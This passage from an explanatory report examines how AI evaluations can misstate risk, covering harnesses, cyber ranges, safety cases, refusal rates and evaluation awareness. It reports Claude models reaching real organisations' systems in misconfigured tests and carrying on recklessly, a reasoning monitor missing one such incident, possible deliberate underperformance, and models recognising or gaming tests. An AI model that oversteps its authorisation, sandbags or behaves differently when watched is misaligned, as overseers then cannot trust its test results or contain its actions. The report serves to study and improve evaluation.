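Once results from two configurations are published, people also mix them up. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* describes how the press, including TNW, compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, although Sol's score came from the Standard harness. Astra's like-for-like score was 62.7%, which is still a large improvement.

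Tools can add further ability. ARC Prize also ran Astra in a third harness that let it run its own code. The model wrote search algorithms and planners for individual games, and in more involved runs it built small software libraries. ARC Prize treats these results as the combined performance of the model and its tools. A deployed agent with a code interpreter also combines a model with tools, so a test of the model alone covers only part of the agent.

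### How much computing the test allows

A model that works on a problem for longer can try more approaches, but a test has to stop somewhere. Developers usually set the limit in tokens, the small pieces of text that a model reads and writes. McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, measured how much models gain when the limit rises well above the usual one:

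| benchmark | usual limit, in tokens | raised limit | average gain, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert knowledge) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
| HealthBench (medicine) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

The two large averages conceal big differences between models, and the FrontierMath figure is based on only 12 problems. The contrast between benchmarks is still useful because it shows that a low limit does little harm on HealthBench, where models stop improving early, but can hide a good deal of ability in mathematics.

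A token limit can also hide ability in hacking. On a set of 71 hacking puzzles, the scores of all ten models that AISI tested were still rising at the limit of 50 million tokens. A score that is still rising is a lower bound on what the model can do, but an inability argument requires an upper bound. McFadyen and colleagues also found that newer models usually perform better at large token budgets, where they solve harder tasks. A developer who keeps last year's limit for consistency may therefore miss more of each new model's ability.

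Generous tests can instead overstate what a deployed system would do. The researchers let a model submit up to 999 answers and counted a run as a success if any of them was correct. In half of the runs on the main benchmarks, they also told the model whether each answer was right. On Humanity's Last Exam, repeated attempts added 25.2 points with this feedback and 9.3 without it. A user who doesn't know the answer can't supply such feedback, so the higher score overstates what the model would do for that user. This is less of a problem for hacking tests, because an intruder can usually see whether an attempt has worked.

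### Simulated networks and defended ones

AISI measures how well a model can attack an organisation by having it try to take over simulated networks called cyber ranges. One of these, The Last Ones, imitates a corporate network and requires 32 steps, from exploring the network to controlling all of it. AISI estimates the whole attack would take a human about 20 hours.

The range has no active defenders or defensive software, and it does not penalize the model for actions that would set off alarms in a real company. AISI therefore concluded from Mythos Preview's success only that the model could attack small, weakly defended networks once somebody had given it access. AISI could not tell whether the model would succeed against a well-defended network.

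A failure on a range can also mislead. Cooling Tower imitates an industrial control system, but the first checkpoint of Mythos Preview got stuck in the part made up of ordinary office computers. It never got far enough to try an attack on industrial equipment, so its failure was hardly any evidence about such attacks.

AISI responded by building harder ranges. The hardest, Zero Energy, imitates a company doing sensitive research and has stronger security controls, including automated protection on individual machines. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* notes that Zero Energy, unlike The Last Ones, has no planted route to compromise. GPT-6 Astra and its successor GPT-6.2 Astra took control in every completed run, while GPT-5.6 Sol never did.

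Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) lists ways in which Zero Energy still differs from a company's network. Zero Energy has no security team and no AI system responding to intrusions. AISI turned off one of Windows' built-in protections because it worked badly on simulated machines, and the software lacked the latest security updates. A network misconfiguration also gave the models a better starting position than AISI had intended. These differences all make the attack easier than it would be against a well-run organisation.

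It is less clear whether other omissions make the range easier or harder to attack. The range has no cloud services, although most organisations rely on them, and no real users or old systems. Old systems are often the weakest part of a company's network, so leaving them out could make the range harder to attack than a real network. Peter Haigh of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre said the simulated network may be more secure than many live ones. He also warned against reading the result as proof that AI can reliably compromise any hardened organisation, or that a model could evade a capable security team.

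A few experiments have added defenders. In *Dynamic Cyber Ranges*, Mayoral-Vilches, Sanz-Gómez and colleagues (2026) ran an AI attacker on several ranges, first alone and then against AI agents that strengthened the network's defences and responded to intrusions. On networks of 6 and 30 machines, the attacker captured every target when alone and none against the most effective defence. On a military-style range, the number of compromised machines fell from 16 to zero. On a corporate range, the defender reduced the number by only 45%, and a smaller defending model did not reduce it.

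These results show that an undefended range can greatly overstate an attacker's success, but they don't show how much to lower AISI's figures. Several of the researchers work for companies that sell security AI or cyber ranges. The runs on the 6-machine and 30-machine networks also ended after an hour, whereas GPT-6.2 Astra's median successful run on Zero Energy took 15.4 hours. A defence that holds for an hour might not hold for fifteen, though a longer attack gives defenders more time to notice it.

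Installed defensive software can also fail to detect an attacker. In a separate exercise, AISI let AI agents look for weaknesses in a copy of its own systems with defences identical to the live ones. One basic commercial alerting product flagged none of the agents' activity.

### Test environments that were not isolated

The misconfigured network in Zero Energy gave the models an advantage that AISI had not planned. In the summer of 2026, AI companies reported a more serious kind of mistake, in which test environments they had assumed were isolated turned out to be connected to the internet.

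On 21 July, OpenAI disclosed that some of its models had broken out of an isolated environment and reached systems belonging to Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data. Anthropic then reviewed 141,006 of its own cybersecurity test runs. Its report *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes three incidents, involving six runs, in which a Claude model gained unauthorised access to a real organisation's systems. The prompts told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open, so it did not need to break out. Neither Anthropic nor Irregular, the outside firm that supplied the environment, had noticed the misconfiguration.

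Six runs in 141,006, or about 4 in 100,000, can't serve as a failure rate because the denominator should include only runs with an open connection, which were presumably far fewer. The count of six was also incomplete. In August, Anthropic found a set of connected runs that its search had missed, including a fourth incident from January. It then scanned about 481 million transcripts, had Claude review the 9.2 million that looked most relevant, and found no other case as serious as these four.

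OpenAI had a similar incident in an environment from the same supplier, according to a commentary in SC Media. Irregular later traced its customers' disclosures to one issue in a single test scenario. Even when two companies each hire an outside evaluator, their results may not be independent evidence, because a shared fault in the environment can invalidate both.

AISI reported another incident that August, in which Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions on the live internet. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* explains that AISI had deliberately given the model internet access. The case raises questions about the model's conduct and about containment, but nobody was mistaken about whether the model had internet access.

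It is hard to infer deployment risk from the Anthropic runs because the models' instructions were false. Few products would tell a model to attack a target and assure it that everything it can reach is part of an exercise, so the test could overstate the risk from ordinary use. Anthropic at first leaned towards this view and called the incidents closer to an operational failure than a model failure. It later withdrew that assessment. After replaying parts of the transcripts with altered evidence, it concluded that the models had been reckless and had interpreted evidence in ways that favoured carrying on.

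The replays also show how strongly the instructions and the model version can affect behaviour. When researchers added hints that nobody had authorised the attack, Claude Opus 4.7 went ahead significantly less often. Giving Mythos 5 clearer evidence that its surroundings were real had no meaningful effect until the evidence became unambiguous. In a simulated exercise modelled on the incidents, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, against about 30% for the newer Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. Applying Mythos 5's result to Mythos 5.1 would have overstated the newer model's risk, at least in that exercise.

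All the incidents occurred with the safeguards for released models switched off. Evaluators switch them off to learn what a model could do if someone got around them. To claim that the released product is safer, a developer has to test the safeguards as well. Anthropic checked several of them against the three incidents it had studied in depth. The filters on one released model, Claude Fable 5, would have blocked all three, and another set of filters would have blocked two. A monitor that reads a model's reasoning would have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because the reasoning led it to classify the environment as simulated. Three known incidents are a very small test, but they show that "the product has safeguards" is too vague a bridge assumption.

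"The environment is isolated" is a useful claim because an engineer can check it by trying to reach the internet from the test machine. Anthropic acknowledges that validating every access path beforehand would have helped reveal the problem. The SC Media commentary recommends recording the harness version, network permissions, permitted targets and safeguards for every run. If someone discovers a fault months later, the evaluator can identify which results it affects.

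### Imitating an agent's tools

Agents are hard to test in isolation because their work depends on live files, services and other people's data. An unreleased model acting on the real systems could cause the harm that the test is meant to prevent, but an empty copy of those systems leaves out much of what the agent would encounter in deployment.

Williams and colleagues tried to solve this when they extended their replay method from chat to coding agents. They used about 120,000 records of OpenAI employees working with Codex. Whenever the new model called a tool, a second language model invented the tool's reply. The researchers gave this simulator several aids:

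- the original record, so that it could repeat a real reply when the new model made the same call;
- the code as it stood at the time, in which it could run commands that needed no outside connection;
- a searchable collection of past tool calls and their replies;
- read-only access to network services.

The original record also let the simulator reproduce temporary faults, which matter because unexpected tool failures often lead to bad behaviour. In the refund example, if the payment system never timed out during the test, the test would not reveal the agent's habit of paying again after a timeout.

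To measure realism, the researchers showed a language model judge the start of a session and two continuations in random order, one real and one simulated, and asked it to pick the real one. Without the aids, the judge picked the simulated continuation in 11.6% of comparisons, so it usually recognised the imitation. With all the aids, it picked the simulated continuation in 49.5%.

A score of 50% means that this judge did no better than chance. That is a strong result for the simulation, particularly because the real continuations came from GPT-5.4 and the simulated ones from GPT-5.5, so the judge could have used differences between the models as clues, as well as flaws in the tools' replies.

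A different judge might do better. GPT-5.4 acted as both simulator and judge, so the two could share blind spots. The researchers also improved the prompts over eight rounds, alternately making the simulator more convincing and the judge more perceptive. That is a sensible way to build a simulator, but it means the final score comes from a judge that the simulator's prompts were tuned against. A person who works with the code every day, or the model under test, might notice things that this judge missed.

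A score near 50% also does not show that simulated agents fail as often as real ones. Suppose the simulation is perfect in 99% of sessions and obviously fake in the other 1%. The judge would pick the simulated continuation as the real one half the time in the first group and never in the second. Its overall rate would be 0.99 × 50%, or 49.5%, which is the score OpenAI reports. If serious failures occur mainly in that 1%, perhaps because those sessions involve unusual services, the simulation could miss most of them and still get this score. An average of 50% could also combine sessions where the judge identifies the simulation correctly with others where it picks the simulation over the original.

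Comparing failure rates is a more direct check. When GPT-5.4 replayed its own past sessions with simulated tools, the rates of several kinds of misbehaviour were similar to those in the real records. This supports using the simulation for that model and OpenAI's employees, but it is weaker evidence for a new model, because the old records are less useful when the new model acts very differently. If the retailer's new agent checks parcel deliveries before paying refunds and the old one never did, the old sessions contain no delivery records for the simulator to copy.

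## Task scores in place of real-world harm

Heart-attack survivors who have many irregular heartbeats are more likely to die suddenly than those who have few. In the 1980s, doctors therefore gave many survivors drugs that suppress irregular beats, expecting fewer deaths. The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial tested this expectation. Its investigators randomly assigned each patient to a drug or a placebo only after checking that the drug suppressed the patient's irregular beats, so by the usual measure the treatment had already worked for everyone in the trial. In 1991 the investigators reported that, over an average of ten months, 63 of 755 patients on encainide or flecainide had died (8.3%), compared with 26 of 743 on placebo (3.5%).

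In medicine, a surrogate endpoint, such as a count of irregular heartbeats, is a proxy for the outcome patients care about. AI developers use a similar proxy when they treat a model's score on hacking puzzles or biology questions as evidence about the harm people could do with the model. They can be wrong about the harm even when the tests are realistic and the scores are accurate.

### Prentice's criterion

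The statistician Ross Prentice proposed in 1989 that a surrogate is valid for a treatment if a test of the treatment's effect on the surrogate is also a valid test of its effect on the true outcome. In practice, the surrogate has to predict the outcome, and it also has to account for the treatment's whole effect on that outcome. With T for the true outcome, S for the surrogate and Z for the treatment, the second requirement is

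P(T | S, Z) = P(T | S)

Once we know a patient's surrogate, knowing which treatment the patient received should tell us nothing more about the chance of death.

A correlation between surrogate and outcome meets only the first requirement. In an invented example, 6% of untreated patients with many irregular heartbeats die within a year, compared with 2% of those with few. A drug that moves patients from "many" to "few" ought to save four lives in a hundred. But if the drug also causes a different and deadlier rhythm, 8% of treated patients might die. Patients with few irregular beats would then die at a rate of 2% without the drug and 8% with it, so the treatment would affect the risk of death even among patients with the same surrogate value.

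For an AI model, S is a test score, T is harm in the world, and Z is whatever the developer changed, such as the training method. A score that tracked harm across last year's models may not track it in this year's if the developer trains them differently. Checking this requires data on both the score and the harm, with and without the change. Medical researchers can get such data from trials that count deaths. Nobody has it for catastrophic misuse of AI, and nobody should try to collect it, so the developer has to argue in the safety case that the score still tracks harm.

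### From hacking puzzles to a claim about cyberattacks

Goemans, Buhl and colleagues (2024), in *Safety case template for frontier AI*, set out such an argument in full. The researchers, from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) and the UK institute now called AISI, wanted to make explicit the reasoning that developers were already using when they called a model safe because it had done badly on hacking tests. Their example has four steps:

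| step | example | what it assumes |
|---|---|---|
| risk model | with the system's help, a technical person without security training finds and exploits flaws in critical infrastructure as well as a cybersecurity apprentice | the list of risk models includes the easiest routes to serious harm |
| proxy tasks | puzzles in which the solver finds or exploits a flaw to retrieve a hidden string | a system that fails these can't give that help |
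| threshold | the score an apprentice would get | people in the baseline experiment perform like real attackers |
| score | the system stays below the threshold in every evaluation setup | evaluators brought out the system's full ability |

In the first step, the developer looks for the attacks that demand the least skill, because it can't test every possible attack, and argues that a system incapable of these is unlikely to manage anything worse. This argument fails if someone knows an easier attack, and Goemans and colleagues note that governments may keep some attack methods secret. The list also covers only conventional attacks. For new kinds of attack, the template relies on monitoring after release and a plan to respond. The researchers point out that the harm might come faster than the response, and that developers have strong commercial reasons not to withdraw a model.

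The second step is probably the weakest. Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *Declare and Justify*, explain that success at the proxy must be necessary for success at the dangerous task. If somebody can get into a network by persuading an employee to hand over a password, a model that writes persuasive messages may be dangerous even if it can't find any software flaws. Barnett and Thiergart think developers may be able to rule out such alternatives when the worry is human attackers, whose methods experts can study. But they see no clear way to do so for an AI system acting on its own, which might find routes no human would try.

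The threshold depends on how well people do at the same tasks, and volunteers in an experiment may lack a real attacker's motivation. The developer also picks the tasks. Evaluators under commercial pressure could choose ones the system does badly on, which Goemans and colleagues list as a defeater. They suggest that outsiders review the selection.

A low score may only mean that the evaluators didn't try hard enough or, more speculatively, that the model underperformed on purpose. The way a developer counts attempts can also greatly change the result. According to *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims*, Google DeepMind first reported a score of about 0.15 on its one test of AI research ability, then recalculated the same model's score to allow several attempts and got about 0.72.

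Goemans and colleagues treat each claim as true or false, and suggest that later work attach probabilities. If each of the four assumptions has a 90% chance of being true and they are independent, the chance that all four are true is about 66%. The system might still be harmless if an assumption is false, but this argument wouldn't show it.

Company reports often leave out most of the chain of reasoning. *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims* says that companies usually don't explain why their results, which often look strong, indicate safety. The template at least gives a reviewer something specific to disagree with.

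### From red-team effort to a risk estimate

An inability argument is no use for a model that has the dangerous ability. The developer then has to argue that its safeguards will stop people from using it. Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues (2025), in *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*, work through a hypothetical case of this kind. They measure how much time skilled testers need to get past the safeguards, and convert that time into an estimate of harm:

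1. Experts write a set of harmful requests that represent what a malicious novice would ask.
2. A red team, meaning people paid to get around the safeguards, tries to obtain answers. The developer records how many requests each tester gets answered and how long that takes.
3. The developer adds time for safeguards that it tests separately, such as account bans, and fits a curve to the results.
4. An uplift model combines this curve with estimates of how many people attempt the harm each year, how long they persist, how likely they are to succeed after a given time, and how much damage a success does.

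The model treats a safeguard purely as a delay. If some amount of work with the unprotected assistant gives a 1% chance of success, the same work plus the time spent evading safeguards also gives a 1% chance. Annual risk is the number of attempts, times the damage per success, times the average chance of success across people with different amounts of patience.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that 100 people a year attempt some harm and that safeguards double the time everything takes:

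| time a person will spend | people | success with no assistant | with unprotected assistant | with safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 weeks | 80 | 0.1% | 1% | 0.2% |
| 20 weeks | 20 | 0.5% | 3% | 1% |

We expect 0.18 successes a year without the assistant, 1.4 with the assistant but no safeguards, and 0.36 with the assistant and safeguards. The safeguards therefore reduce the added risk from 1.22 successes a year to 0.18.

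Suppose that 50 of the 100 people would persist for twenty weeks. The protected assistant then adds 0.30 successes a year, two thirds more than before, although the red team's results haven't changed. How patient attackers are can't be learned from watching a red team. In the example case, the estimate of their patience comes from a survey of experts.

Clymer and colleagues openly assume that the requests represent real misuse, that the tested safeguards are no stronger than the deployed ones, and that red-team members are more competent on average than the novices they represent. The uplift model adds six more assumptions, "some of which are false", though the researchers think a developer can choose conservative versions of them. One is that attempts are independent, which fails if somebody publishes a reliable way around the safeguards. Everyone's delay would then shrink at once, and the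 added risk in my invented table could return to 1.22.

The example case addresses this with continuous red-teaming after release. In one simulation, the risk took three months to cross the threshold after the safeguards failed, and the developer had promised to respond within one month. That margin depends on the same uncertain inputs, and the researchers call the whole exercise a toy model. They say the argument is hard to make for harms that need only a few requests, and leave open what to do about harms that unfold too quickly for a response.

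A developer can at least compare one imitation of an attacker with another. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* describes how the company built an automated red-teaming system and compared its results with the findings of outsiders who had earned rewards for breaking its biological-weapons filters between April and September 2026. The goal was for the system to match or exceed the outsiders' combined findings, and in October Anthropic declared the goal met. This is useful evidence about the strength of the red team, but both groups consist of testers, so it does not show how many malicious people there are or how long they persist.

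### Novices in a laboratory

Biology is where researchers have come closest to checking a test score against the ability it is supposed to indicate. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience and gave them eight weeks to attempt five tasks that together model the making of a virus from a known genetic sequence. They randomly assigned 77 to use language models and the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone. The models ran without their safety filters, and the staff who judged the results didn't know which participants had used the models.

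Four people with language models completed the core sequence of three tasks (5.2%), compared with five who had only the internet (6.6%). These results alone don't show whether the models helped, because the 95% interval for the ratio between the groups runs from 0.24 to 2.62. The models might have cut the completion rate by three quarters or more than doubled it.

The researchers had planned for completion rates of 18.8% without the models and 40.4% with them. Because the tasks were much harder than expected, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. The lack of a significant difference is therefore weak evidence against a doubling.

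Other results suggest a modest benefit. In the cell-growing task, 68.8% of the language-model group succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the others. Chance alone would produce a gap at least that large in the models' favour about 6% of the time. The language-model group was also ahead at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps. After seeing the data, the researchers fitted a statistical model to all five tasks together and estimated that language models made success at a typical task 1.42 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. They based their conclusion that a large effect is unlikely mainly on this analysis.

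The trial's results were weaker than benchmarks alone would have led people to expect. On the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of questions about practical laboratory problems, the test's makers reported in 2025 that OpenAI's o3 scored 43.8%, while expert virologists with internet access averaged 22.1%. The trial's participants could use o3, and Hong and colleagues had chosen the models partly for their results on this test.

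The researchers offer two explanations for the gap. Experts write the benchmark questions in technical language, but a novice may not know what to ask or notice when an answer is wrong. In the trial, the models often gave wrong answers on the task that required analysing genetic sequences. Participants may also have used the models poorly, since 40% never uploaded an image. But participants who used the models more did no better at growing cells. Both groups rated YouTube as their most helpful resource, which makes sense for skills that are easier to learn by watching than by reading.

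The trial is also a proxy, because nobody in it was trying to cause harm and its conditions differed from those of a real attempt. The organisers supplied the laboratory and materials and let people practise the tasks separately, which made the trial easier than a real attempt. But participants couldn't study the tasks at home or ask anyone for help, which made it harder.

The trial also doesn't show what 2026 models would do. Participants began with models such as Claude Opus 4, Gemini 2.5 and o3. GPT-5 arrived with about two weeks left, and Claude Opus 4.1 in the final week. The trial examined the link between benchmark scores and laboratory work for one generation of models, and in Prentice's terms a new generation counts as a new treatment. Later models may make fewer errors, and people may have become better at using them. According to WHDH's *Anthropic says it blocked misuse of its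 AI*, Anthropic said in September 2026 that its 2025 models were well below the level at which they could meaningfully help a sophisticated user with dangerous biological research, but that it could no longer give that assurance for its current models. That statement concerns skilled users, so it doesn't contradict the trial, but it is a good reason not to apply the trial's result to current models.

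### Tests that reject correct answers

A score can also make a model look less capable than it is. SWE-bench Verified, for years a standard measure of programming ability, consists of 500 problems that programmers had already fixed in open-source software. The model writes its own fix without seeing the tests, and the fix counts only if the repaired program passes all of them. Programmers vetted every problem before the benchmark's release in 2024.

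OpenAI's *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* (February 2026) describes an audit of 138 problems that o3 had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each problem. They found serious faults in the tests or the description for 59.4% of the problems. The most common fault, found in 35.5% of the problems, was a test so narrow that it rejected correct solutions, for instance because it required one particular way of writing the fix.

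These percentages don't apply to the whole benchmark, because OpenAI audited only problems that o3 had trouble with. But 59.4% of the 138 audited problems is about 82, or 16% of the full set. If none of the 82 were solvable as written, a perfect programmer would score about 84%.

Nobody would have spotted this from the scores alone, since they level off whether the model or the test has reached its limit. OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement but later found serious faults in about 30% of its 731 public tasks too, according to NeuronFeed's *OpenAI finds 30% of SWE-Bench Pro coding tasks contain evaluation flaws*. Faulty tasks might partly explain why larger computing budgets hardly raised SWE-bench Pro scores in experiments by McFadyen and colleagues, since more computing can't help a model pass a test that rejects the right answer.

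When an inability argument relies on tests like these, a reviewer should look for evidence that a person or another system has passed every task the model failed.

### What refusal rates measure

Developers who judge a chatbot's safety by how often it declines harmful requests make much the same mistake as a retailer who judges a refund agent by how often it pays wrong refunds. An agent that refused every refund would have a perfect record, but customers with valid claims would get nothing.

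Anthropic's *Building strong safety evaluations* (13 November 2026) says a safety evaluation should measure whether a model's response makes harm more or less likely, and how severe the harm would be. A refusal rate measures neither. Ryan's *Anthropic Warns AI Safety Scores Can Be Misleading* reports the company's main example, a model that refuses every question about suicide. This model would do well on a refusal test but fail a person in crisis, who needs support and directions to human help.

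Refusal rates can even make the more dangerous of two models look safer. Suppose one model refuses 98 of 100 dangerous requests and gives full instructions for the other two. Another refuses 70 and answers the other 30 with general safety information that wouldn't help anyone carry out the harm. The first model has the better refusal rate, even though it is the only one that has helped anyone do damage. Anthropic recommends that models help with legitimate requests in fields such as biology and cybersecurity but withhold the operational details. It also wants developers to count how often a model refuses harmless requests, so that a model can't look safe merely by being unhelpful.

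A model's refusal of an opening message may also be weak evidence that it is safe. Business Standard describes Anthropic's example of a user who asks for help finding a financially secure partner for a recently widowed relative. Each question seems innocent, but together they reveal a plan for a romance scam. Anthropic therefore has one model play the user and respond to the tested model, which fails if any of its replies is inappropriate.

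This is a clear improvement, though scores from conversations of different lengths can't be compared directly. The simulated user is another proxy. If it gives up sooner than real scammers do, or tries fewer approaches, the test will still overstate the model's safety.

### Optimising the proxy

Doctors were using the heart drugs in the 1991 results because they suppressed irregular beats. When people select or train something to improve a surrogate, they favour anything that moves the surrogate, including things that do nothing for the real outcome or make it worse. Economists call a version of this Goodhart's law, which holds that a statistical regularity tends to break down once people use it for control.

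Some of the error comes from chance. Suppose a developer tries 20 variants of its safety training, and the model's true failure rate is 5% with every one. The developer tests each variant on 200 prompts and releases the one with the fewest failures. The variants will average about 10 failures each, but the best of the 20 will typically have about 5. The developer then reports a failure rate of 2.5%, half the true one. Testing that variant on new prompts would correct the error.

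Testing on new prompts won't reveal the problem if training has changed the behaviour that the grader rewards without reducing the harm. According to Business Standard, Anthropic warns that an AI judge may rate a reply as safe because it includes a warning, even if the reply also contains harmful information. Training against that judge would teach a model to add warnings, so its score would rise on every new set of prompts while its replies stayed as useful to a criminal as before. Before training, warnings might have been a sign of a cautious model, so the judge's ratings could have closely matched those of human reviewers when they checked it.

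Test questions can also end up in a model's training data, and the model may then recognise the answers. OpenAI mentioned the need for uncontaminated replacements when it dropped SWE-bench Verified. A single benchmark can have both faulty tests that lower scores and leaked answers that raise them, and there's no reason to expect the two errors to cancel out.

In an inability argument, the developer wants a low score rather than a high one. It could get one by training the model to decline anything that looks like a hacking puzzle, while leaving the model's knowledge of hacking intact. Users who phrased the task differently would still get help. If the developer wants credit for removing an ability, it should have to show that the model also lacks that ability on tasks it wasn't trained on.

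### When an easy test supports a strong claim

Despite these problems, a crude proxy can be good evidence if we know in which direction it is wrong. Suppose a model can't find a flaw in a short program even when someone tells it which file to look in. It is very unlikely to find one in a large, unfamiliar system without a hint. Because the test is easier than the real task, failing it is stronger evidence that the model lacks the ability than failing a realistic test would be.

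The argument relies on a simple inequality:

chance of success at the harmful task ≤ chance of success at the proxy

This requirement is much weaker than Prentice's because the proxy doesn't have to predict harm, and a model that can do the proxy task may still be harmless. The inequality holds if every route to the harm goes through the proxy task and the proxy is at least as easy for the model as the corresponding part of the real task. If some routes avoid the proxy, the right-hand side must also include their chance of success, and the test gives no information about that chance.

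The "easy" task must be easy for the model being tested, not just for people. Reading a label in a screenshot is trivial for people, but a model with poor vision may fail a puzzle that requires it and still be able to carry out the attack in text. The test must also be able to record a success, which many tests in SWE-bench Verified could not do. The model must be trying to succeed, and it must have at least the tools, computing budget and outside help that a real user could give it.

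Even then, a model that fails a limited number of attempts may still be able to do the task. If a model fails all of 100 independent attempts at a proxy task, the 3/n rule puts an upper bound of about 3% on its success rate. A model with a 3% success rate would have a 95% chance of succeeding at least once in its next 100 attempts, which is enough for an attacker who can tell when an attempt has worked. *New website analyzing AI companies’ model evals* quotes a more cautious rule that Anthropic once planned to use, which would count a task as passed if the model succeeded once in ten tries, because someone could probably raise a 10% success rate much higher without great difficulty.

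The bigger limitation is that the argument works only while models fail the easy tests. Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* found that automatically graded questions made up about 40% of Anthropic's biological risk evaluations, 50% of OpenAI's and 80% of Google DeepMind's. Once models outscore experts on such questions, a developer can no longer cite the scores as evidence of inability. It can still argue that passing doesn't imply real danger, as the laboratory trial suggests for novices using 2025 models, but that argument needs evidence from something closer to the real task.

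Anthropic has moved in that direction with exercises in which experts use a model to plan difficult biological work. thezvi, in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, quotes the results for Claude Mythos 5.2. In one scenario, 13 of 16 participants said they could not have finished within 16 hours without the model. Graders estimated that reproducing the submitted reports without it would take 15 working days, compared with 8.4 days for reports produced with an earlier model, Opus 5.5. But no report scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility.

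These exercises resemble the feared use much more closely than a quiz does, but the first two results rest on opinions about what would have happened without the model. Hong and colleagues found evidence that such opinions can mislead. During their trial, people without language models became more convinced that the models would have helped, while people who had them became less convinced.

Anthropic concluded that Mythos 5.2 had not crossed its next threshold for biological risk. thezvi agrees, but asks what higher number would have led to the opposite conclusion. A developer that doesn't set that number before the test can describe almost any result as a modest improvement on the last one, and a series of modest improvements could add up to a dangerous model.

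## Systems that behave differently under test

Volkswagen and its sister brands sold about 590,000 diesel cars in the United States, from model years 2009 to 2016, with software that recognised an official emissions test. The US Environmental Protection Agency's *Learn About Volkswagen Violations* explains that the software turned the emission controls fully on only during the test. The cars met the standard in the laboratory but emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides, a harmful air pollutant, in normal driving.

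A laboratory emissions test is easy to recognise because it varies little. The car stands on rollers and follows a fixed sequence of speeds, and nobody turns the steering wheel. According to the official notice of violation, quoted in Scientific American's *Volkswagen Uses Software to Fool EPA Pollution Tests*, Volkswagen's software used steering position, speed, running time and air pressure to detect whether a test was under way.

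Thompson, Carder and colleagues (2014) exposed the gap between laboratory and road emissions in *In-Use Emissions Testing of Light-Duty Diesel Vehicles in the United States*. The International Council on Clean Transportation (ICCT), a nonprofit, had hired these West Virginia University researchers to test a Volkswagen Jetta, a Volkswagen Passat and a BMW X5. They fitted the cars with portable equipment to measure exhaust and drove them over set routes in California. According to ICCT's *In-use emissions testing of light-duty diesel vehicles in the U.S.*, one car also covered nearly 4,000 kilometres between California and Washington State, and two of the three were also tested in a laboratory.

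WVU Today's *WVU study found elevated levels of emissions from Volkswagen vehicles* (2015) reports that one Volkswagen emitted 15 to 35 times the standard on the road and the other 5 to 20 times. UBC Wiki's *VW NOx emissions WVU* identifies the dirtier car as the Jetta and gives the limit as 0.043 grams per kilometre, so the Jetta emitted roughly 0.6 to 1.5 grams of NOx per kilometre on the road.

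A car can pollute more on the road than in the laboratory because it climbs hills or accelerates harder than the test cycle requires, so high road emissions didn't prove that anyone had cheated. But they gave the regulators a reason to investigate, which routine checks on cars already in use had not done. CARB's *EPA, California Notify Volkswagen of Clean Air Act Violations* reports that Volkswagen admitted using the software in September 2015, after the EPA and California's air regulator demanded an explanation.

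### Why more tests of the same kind do not help

The refund agent made more mistakes in long sessions whether or not anyone was testing it, so more tests of long sessions would reveal the problem. The Volkswagens' emissions, however, depended on whether the software classified a drive as a test, so the cars would have kept passing even if regulators had put thousands more of them through the laboratory cycle.

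A system that recognises tests has two failure rates f(s) for the same situation s, one when it takes the situation for a test and one when it doesn't. Reweighting the test results corrects how often each situation occurs, but it still uses the failure rate measured in tests, which is the wrong one for deployment.

Technically, driving with a turning steering wheel is an untested situation, since no laboratory test included it. The software is therefore an example of the earlier result that two systems can look identical in every test. The usual remedy is to add the missing situation to the test, as the retailer could add photographs. But adding steeper hills to the laboratory cycle would have achieved little if the car's software could still detect that the car was on rollers. The evaluator has to remove whatever lets the system recognize the test, and may not know what that is.

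Suppose a model fails 1% of the time when it classifies its situation as real use, and never when it classifies it as a test. It classifies 99% of tests correctly but mistakes 5% of real use for tests.

| | in tests | in real use |
|---|---|---|
| share the model takes for a test | 99% | 5% |
| share the model takes for real use | 1% | 95% |
| overall failure rate | 1% × 1% = 0.01% | 95% × 1% = 0.95% |

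The real rate is 95 times the measured one. If the refund agent, which has a limit of 0.5%, had these rates, it would pass the test with a measured rate one-fiftieth of the limit, but its real rate in service would be almost twice the limit.

Tests can also overstate how often a model fails, because a model may behave worse when it thinks nothing is real. In the cybersecurity incidents of 2026, models attacked real organisations after their instructions told them they were in a simulation. If a model fails only when it thinks nothing is real, and then 1% of the time, the same recognition rates give failure rates of 0.99% in tests and 0.05% in use. An evaluator therefore needs to know both how often the model suspects a test and what it does when it suspects one.

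### Recognising a test, thinking about it and acting on it

People use "evaluation awareness" for three things that need different evidence. A model may be able to tell a test from real use when asked. It may mention unprompted, in its own reasoning, that it might be in a test. It may also behave differently as a result, which makes the test result misleading. A model can have the first ability without ever using it.

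Williams and colleagues measured all three for GPT-5.2. For the first, they gave a separate copy of the model a finished transcript and asked whether it came from an evaluation or from real use. For the second, a monitor searched the original model's reasoning for statements that it was being tested for alignment, meaning whether it pursues the goals its developers intend. For the third, another monitor searched for "metagaming", or reasoning about how the work was being overseen or scored.

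| source of transcripts | classified as a test when asked | states it is in an alignment test | metagaming |
|---|---|---|---|
| real ChatGPT use | 5.38% | 0.018% | 0.12% |
| replayed conversations | 5.12% | 0.007% | 0.076% |
| tests for scheming | 99.99% | 26.80% | 61.87% |
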